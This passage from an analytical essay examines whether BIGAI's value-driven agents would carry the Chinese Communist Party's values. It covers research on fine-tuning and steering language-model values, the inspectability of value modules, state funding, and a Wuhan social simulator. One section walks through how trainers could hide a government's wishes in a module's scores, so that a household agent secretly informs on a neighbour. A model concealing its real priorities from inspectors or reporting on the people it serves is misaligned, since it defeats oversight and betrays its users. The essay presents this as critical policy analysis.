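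One collection, WildChat, contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Training on it raised the smallest model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the probability was close to its peak after about 9% of the training. The other collection, Alpaca, consists of made-up tasks for teaching a model to follow instructions. It raised the same model's support for immigration by 15 points and hardly changed its neutrality. Engineers who chose Alpaca to make a model more useful would have unintentionally shifted its position on immigration.

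Models then usually go through a second stage of training, in which they learn which of two answers people prefer. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage rarely changed values much, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. In standard data, the preferred and rejected answers often express similar values, so they provide little signal for changing the model's values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly differed in values, this stage did reshape the models' values. A company with a political target could build such pairs.

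Evidence on whether fine-tuned values last is mixed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises work by Ji and colleagues (2024), who compare a model to something elastic because further training easily pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour. They attribute this to the original training text being vastly larger than the set of examples used to align the model. In their experiments, models trained on more approved examples behaved better at first but got worse faster when later training pushed in the opposite direction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the reversal is incomplete. Models whose behaviour had returned to its starting point still gave a higher probability to the text they had learned from in fine-tuning, and they could relearn the lost behaviour faster.

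It is also hard to tell from a model's ordinary answers whether it has learned a rule. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models trained in two ways wrote equally acceptable sentences after fine-tuning. But when given prompts designed to trigger the rule, one group was more likely to break it.

A frozen value module preserves an agent's goals better than a language model does. Further training of the agent's skills would leave the list of values and their weights unchanged, and an engineer could confirm this by inspecting them. But an intruder could change the list as easily as an engineer could, while altering a language model's values takes at least some examples and computing power. The function that scores each value would also have to be frozen, or it could drift as language models do.

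Researchers can also alter a language model's values without retraining it. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, a study led from BIGAI, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 17 values in Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B and tried two ways of changing them. One was to tell the model to play a person with a given job and personality. The other was to strengthen one feature a hundredfold using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features.

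Both methods changed more than one value at a time. Playing a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, and strengthening a single feature changed about four in either model. Kang and colleagues tried to predict these side effects by mapping which values influence which. Values the maps marked as affected changed 57% to 74% of the time, but those marked as unaffected also changed 46% to 56% of the time, so an engineer using the maps would still miss many side effects.

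Stronger steering has another drawback. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), researchers found directions inside language models that correspond to Schwartz's ten values and pushed the models along them. The harder they pushed, the more a model expressed the value and the worse it did on a general knowledge test. They chose the strongest push that lowered the score by less than 5 points. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) adds that a push's effect depends on the context, and that pushing along a concept's direction can suppress the concept.

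Changing a weight in a value module has none of these internal side effects, because the scores stay the same. This is probably the clearest technical advantage of Zhu's approach. How large the advantage is remains uncertain, because the steering experiments used small models and a company could instead state weighted values in a language model's instructions, which matched ValuePlanner for faithfulness.

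### What outsiders could read

If officials can inspect a value module, people they would rather keep out might be able to inspect it too. Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of matched requests to show how Chinese language models treat petitions. If a household robot had a file that gave social order a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4, anyone who obtained the file could publish it. A foreign regulator could demand to see it before allowing the robot on sale, and a competitor could put it in an advertisement.

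Written weights would also force officials to be specific about their priorities. They can ask for both harmony and the rule of law without saying which comes first, but an agent that adds up scores needs a number for each. Some officials might prefer a language model because nobody has to approve its priorities in writing.

These constraints work only if outsiders can access the module. A company could keep it on its own servers, as it can with a language model's parameters. The CUV framework's learned profile also has no labels, unlike ValuePlanner's weights.

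A government could also hide its wishes in the scores. The household agent's original weights were 0.6 for privacy and 0.4 for social order. If its trainers teach it that telling an official is confidential and so hardly breaches privacy, reporting's privacy score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. With the original weights, reporting then totals 0.68 and keeping quiet 0.62, so the agent informs on the neighbour even though its file still shows privacy as the more important value.

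An outsider could discover this by asking the agent to score many situations for privacy and looking for strange results. That would be easier than questioning a whole language model, because the scoring function gives a number for one value at a time. But the outsider would still have to guess which situations to try, much as researchers do now when they test chatbots.

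## Whose values the research writes in, and what the state asks of it

A value module can hold any values its designers put in it, so the political charge against BIGAI depends on who supplies those values. Hannas and colleagues expect the Party to supply them. This can be partly tested, because Zhu's group has published examples of the values it has in mind, and both the institute and its official backers have described what they want from AI.

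### The two lists side by side

When He and colleagues describe the three levels of an agent's values, they give fifteen examples.

| Level | Examples in the CUV paper | Also among the twelve official values |
|---|---|---|
| V0 (the agent's own interests) | health, safety, satiety, pleasure, comfort, cleanliness | none |
| V+ (relations with other people) | recognition, privacy, belonging, reputation, etiquette, responsibility | none |
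| V++ (society) | democracy, civilization, the rule of law | all three |

Twelve of the fifteen values are ordinary human needs and concerns. The other three match values on the Party's official list, in the same order. Habit would explain this, since the Party has put its list on posters and in school lessons all over China for more than a decade, and a Chinese academic who needs examples of collective values may well think of it first.

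The official values that He and colleagues leave out are more informative. They name none of the four values for individuals, although responsibility comes close to dedication. An author who wanted to build the Party's list into an agent would probably start with those four, which are the easiest to give a machine. They also leave out harmony, which is probably the most useful of the twelve to a government that wants quiet neighbourhoods. They do include privacy, which is not on the official list and would hinder an agent that reported on its owners.

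This comparison can't rule out the charge. The fifteen values are only examples, and a designer could add patriotism to V without changing any equations. Zhu and his colleagues also wrote in English for an international journal, where a reference to socialist values might have put readers off. But when Zhu's colleagues chose values for a working agent, ValuePlanner, they adapted a list by Schwartz, whose theory has no connection with the Party.

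### What BIGAI tells a Chinese audience

BIGAI has less reason to be discreet in Chinese, and a July 2026 brochure for students, partners and officials is full of official language. The institute calls its way of organising research a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), the leadership's term for concentrating the country's resources on strategic technology. It wants its students to have "feeling for home and country" (家国情怀). The last page refers to "changes unseen in a century", one of Xi's best-known phrases.

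The brochure doesn't mention core socialist values. If BIGAI intended its value functions to include them, the brochure would have been a good place to say so, since it would please officials and have no downside. No published notice, job advertisement or funding call from the institute seems to make the connection either. But this is only modest evidence that BIGAI had no such intention, because an institute like this would normally have a Party branch, and much of what a branch writes stays internal.

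In the brochure, BIGAI does answer the question of whose values the machines should have. It writes that training a general agent means giving it knowledge, value orientations and norms of behaviour, and that this work is closely tied to the foundations of Chinese thought. It describes China's values and ethics as "closer to" the ultimate social ethics towards which human civilisation is evolving. Elsewhere it promises agents that conform to human emotions, ethics and morals. The two statements are consistent only if Chinese ethics is a good guide to everybody's, which many people outside China, and some inside it, would dispute.

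Other Chinese scientists talk in similar terms. Li (2025), in *Cultural values build heart of AI*, reported that at a May 2025 forum on China's cultural strength, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called cultural values a guiding compass for AI. Zhu's appeal to tradition may therefore be ordinary national pride. It may also be convenient, since the Party presents itself as the heir to traditional culture and teaches that the core socialist values grow out of it. An official who reads "Chinese values" in the brochure can take the phrase to include the Party's values without BIGAI having to confirm or deny it.

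The strongest support for the CSET charge is in a less prominent part of the brochure, on a Beijing municipal laboratory for AI safety and standards that three institutions share. The laboratory treats safety as a sequence of three stages. The first, "front-end value modelling" (前端价值建模), covers research on agents driven by causality and value. The second, technical alignment, covers the content, opinions and decisions that AI systems produce. The third, rules for how machines behave, covers the law on humanoid robots.

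The laboratory also hopes to become a leading think tank for the regulators. It lists several rules and bills that its experts apparently advised on, including the Interim Measures of 2023. In the Ministry of Public Security's 2024 cyber-defence exercise, it tested the security of large models with its attack platform.

Some people who work on value modelling also advise the officials who demand socialist values. A regulator who wanted to build the twelve values into a machine would therefore already know the right experts, but this doesn't show that anyone has asked them to do it. The laboratory describes its aim as aligning systems with humans (与人类对齐), and advising on a set of rules doesn't mean having written the clause about socialism. Testing models for weaknesses is also routine security work in many countries.

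### Money, oversight and honours

BIGAI's brochure describes it as a non-profit institute working under the "guidance and support" of Beijing's Party committee and city government, in that order. The city's science and technology commission also supports it. In 2023, with the science ministry's approval, BIGAI and Peking University set up a State Key Laboratory, with Zhu as its director. Peking University lists the laboratory's main tasks as unified theories and cognitive architectures, large-scale task platforms, and an operating system and programming languages for general AI. The university's list doesn't mention values, but BIGAI's own account adds that the agents should fit human ethics and values and help to meet major national needs.

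Guidance from a Party committee hardly distinguishes BIGAI from any other large public research institute in Beijing, including those that build language models. State money also doesn't show whose values a researcher holds. Hannas and colleagues note that American defence agencies funded Zhu's work while he was in the United States, but that funding doesn't show that his image-recognition software reflected the Pentagon's values.

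The comparison does not hold when a researcher refuses. Zhu could leave the United States, and did, but BIGAI could hardly turn down the Party committee that guides it, because it needs the committee's goodwill for money, status and permission to expand. If Beijing's leaders told the institute to put patriotism into TongTong, it would presumably do so, and could do so without publishing anything. The funding therefore shows that the state could get its values written into the research if it asked. The state could do the same with Alibaba or any other Chinese company that has a model to register.

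Zhu has also received political honours. He sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body with no power to legislate. The Party uses it to keep the support of prominent people outside its own ranks, so a famous scientist who returned from America is an obvious member. In 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named him a national model worker. According to the brochure, an exhibition on the "backbone of the republic" also displayed his story in a section on patriotism and loyal service.

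These honours show that the leadership approves of Zhu and probably that he wants its approval, but they reveal little about his machines. Zhu and the state also influence each other. When he compared AI with a nuclear weapons programme, he was asking the state to support his field.

The institute's customers give some idea of what the state and its companies want from BIGAI. BIGAI claims in its brochure to have applications in more than 20 sectors. The examples include health monitoring at a hospital, lesson preparation in over 100 schools, an agent for China Southern Power Grid, another that assembles emergency teams in Hangzhou, Ningbo and other places, help for the operator of China's mobile phone masts, and a system that detects leaks of molten metal in aluminium plants by sound. None of the examples involves propaganda or censorship, though an institute might not advertise such work.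 BIGAI also promotes several related companies, one of which has raised more than a billion yuan, and their investors presumably care more about sales than ideology.

### Zhu's interview about the narrative

In January 2025 Zhu gave an interview to Economic View, a news site run by the state agency China News Service. The interview's title calls the race to general AI "a struggle to control the narrative", which refers to an American narrative, not to machines spreading the Party's story. In CSET's translation, this narrative is that a country needs vast amounts of data, computing power and advanced chips to build general AI. Zhu argues that it discourages companies and investors elsewhere, which helps the United States pull further ahead.

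Controlling the narrative therefore means persuading Chinese officials and investors that there is another route. Zhu is the best-known advocate of such a route, so he has a professional interest in the argument. He also complains that capital rushed into the "battle of the hundred models" in 2023 and produced imitations. He wants China to change how it evaluates and rewards research.

He does use the state's political language. He calls for self-reliance in science, a modernised system of governance and a cultural renaissance, and borrows Mao's military maxim "you fight your way, and I'll fight mine" (你打你的、我打我的). He also wants to use large social simulators to look for forms of governance that suit China.

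Zhu mentions values elsewhere in the interview, when he gives his usual definition of general AI, but he does not say that they should be the Party's. He also says that the mechanism of intelligence is rooted in "subjective idealism". Chinese Marxist textbooks treat subjective idealism as a philosophical error and have long accused Wang Yangming, Zhu's favourite philosopher, of it. Zhu would probably have chosen another term if he were trying to reassure the Party about the ideology of his machines.

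### Official requests for value-driven design

The CSET charge would be much stronger if an official plan, grant or standard called for agents with the Party's values built in. Beijing's May 2023 measures on general AI are a natural place to look, because the city is BIGAI's main local backer. The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) describes their aim as sustainable growth of the sector, with attention to preventing risks. China Justice Observer highlights a public computing centre, open training data, a technology system that includes large models, and uses in government and medical services.

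The measures also appear to back research on general agents driven by value and causality. If so, this is the closest thing to an official request for value-driven design, though it would not specify which values. BIGAI describes TongTong in the same words, so the city may have copied the description of a project it was already funding.

Ideological phrases in such documents can prove little, as the city's wider AI plan for 2023 to 2025 illustrates. The Chinese draft first names Xi Jinping Thought as its guide, then covers original research, bottlenecks in key technologies and the coordination of laboratories and companies. The official English version, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), mentions innovation and self-reliance in its guiding principles but not Xi. The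 city may have dropped the phrase from the final plan, or somebody may have left it out for foreign readers. Either way, the practical content looks much the same without it.

The *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2024) is more troubling. It covers Party propaganda, surveillance and censorship, alongside education, healthcare and the power grid. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform wrote it with three other bodies, including the science commission that supports Zhu's institute, BIGAI. Beijing's officials, including some at that commission, plainly want AI to help with propaganda. But an AI system can write propaganda without believing it, and language models are well suited to the job.

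National documents tend to favour external controls on AI. According to Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, the State Council's guidelines on spreading AI through the economy call for monitoring, early warnings of risk and emergency response. The four principles for AI agents don't require the agent itself to have values either. They would apply equally to an agent with none, though an official could argue that one with sound values is easier to control.

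China's national science foundation comes closer to BIGAI's theory in its 2025 funding guide, which Hannas and colleagues quote. The foundation invites proposals on "humanlike cognitive learning frameworks", in which agents learn by perceiving and acting in complex surroundings, and on realistic simulations with many agents. According to its title, the programme is for methods that people can explain and that generalise. In the quoted passages, the foundation asks for a grasp of causes and physical common sense but not for a readable list of values, though one would fit the programme well.

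Some state money has gone to research that proposes building values into an AI system's design. *由“心”及“智”* (2025), by Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University, reviews current ways of aligning AI with human values, finds them lacking, and recommends embedding psychological mechanisms in the architecture. It draws on theories of how people form values and make moral decisions, and proposes work on alignment goals, motivation, cognitive abilities and the evolution of social behaviour. Its funders include the national science foundation, the city of Beijing and, through an open grant, the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence.

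This is the clearest case of a state-linked laboratory funding something like Zhu's approach, although a grant doesn't mean the laboratory requested the conclusion. Jin and Liu's summary and keywords refer to human values, theory of mind and altruism, which psychologists outside China might also study.

The state pays for research on agents with values and, in other documents, demands socialist values from AI services. There seems to be no document that connects the two. Officials may not need one, given their influence over BIGAI. But the Chinese state readily puts ideological demands in writing, and its detailed rules on what chatbots may say even specify how many keywords a company should block. If officials had decided that agents should have the Party's goals, at least one standard or funding call would probably have mentioned it by now. Or they may not have thought about it yet, since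 value-driven agents are still demonstrations.

### The social simulator in Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues think Zhu's ideas are already being applied in Wuhan, and they describe two projects there. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei announced a platform in 2021 to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. Peking University then opened an institute in Wuhan in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The two groups met at a forum on AI, industry and social governance in October 2024.

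The simulator is a virtual society in which developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services, fill a three-dimensional model of a city with artificial residents, and observe the effects of policy changes. Chen Shuo, who runs BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that it could hold millions of people and used "multi-agent value modeling" to work out how a society operates and how decisions would affect it in the long run. Zhu has said that it can monitor how people move around a city and give early warning of problems.

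Hannas and colleagues see this as general AI learning from the people it governs. In their summary, they describe the AI as "imbued with the Chinese Communist Party's pre-defined values". In the body of the report they say, more cautiously, that values put into the model serve "in part" to protect the Party's priorities. In their notes for this point, they cite their own January report and the Tong Test paper, and mention that the test's standards include "social value" and "group value". Those labels belong to the test's upper levels and don't refer to the Party.

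Chen's phrase about value modelling probably refers instead to modelling what real residents want, since a simulator is useful only if its artificial residents want roughly the same things. Suppose a city government wants to know how a district would react to a new waste incinerator. If the developers gave every simulated resident a strong attachment to harmony, the program would predict calm and the government would be surprised by the protests. To predict accurately, the developers have to model selfish, frightened and stubborn people, including those who dislike the Party.

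The simulator could still do harm. A government could use it to compare ways of announcing the incinerator and choose the one that produced the fewest petitions, or to find out which residents others tend to follow. The simulator would model the citizens' own values, and the threat would come from how well officials understood them. For political control in China, this may be a greater concern than TongTong's beliefs, because it requires no breakthrough in giving machines motives.

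It doesn't require BIGAI's architecture either. Hannas and colleagues cite AgentSociety, a simulator that 16 Tsinghua University researchers published in February 2025, as a further development of the Wuhan idea. Its agents run on language models, although the Chinese press described them as having emotions, needs and motivations. Among other subjects, the researchers study how inflammatory messages spread.

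Zhu calls the Wuhan system a general agent on a social scale and has denied that it is a "city brain", the Chinese term for software that pools a city's data to run traffic, policing and other services. Hannas and colleagues find the connection with city brains and China's "safe city" surveillance programmes "hard to ignore". Their suspicion seems reasonable, because a system that uses data on public services to give officials early warnings does much of what a city brain does. The quoted evidence on the system's purpose is stronger than the evidence on its values.

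They predicted in May 2025 that if the project succeeded, Beijing would extend it to other parts of China. A year later, there is little evidence of this. In its July 2026 brochure, BIGAI still presents the simulator as its way of moving from individual agents to whole societies, and envisions simulations of up to ten billion agents. It also links the simulator to a national base for experiments in social governance, which backed the 2024 forum in Wuhan. The text about the simulator doesn't report a rollout to other cities. The brochure describes a new platform in Chongqing that uses the city's own AI model, but that platform is meant to help people who run one-person companies find customers.
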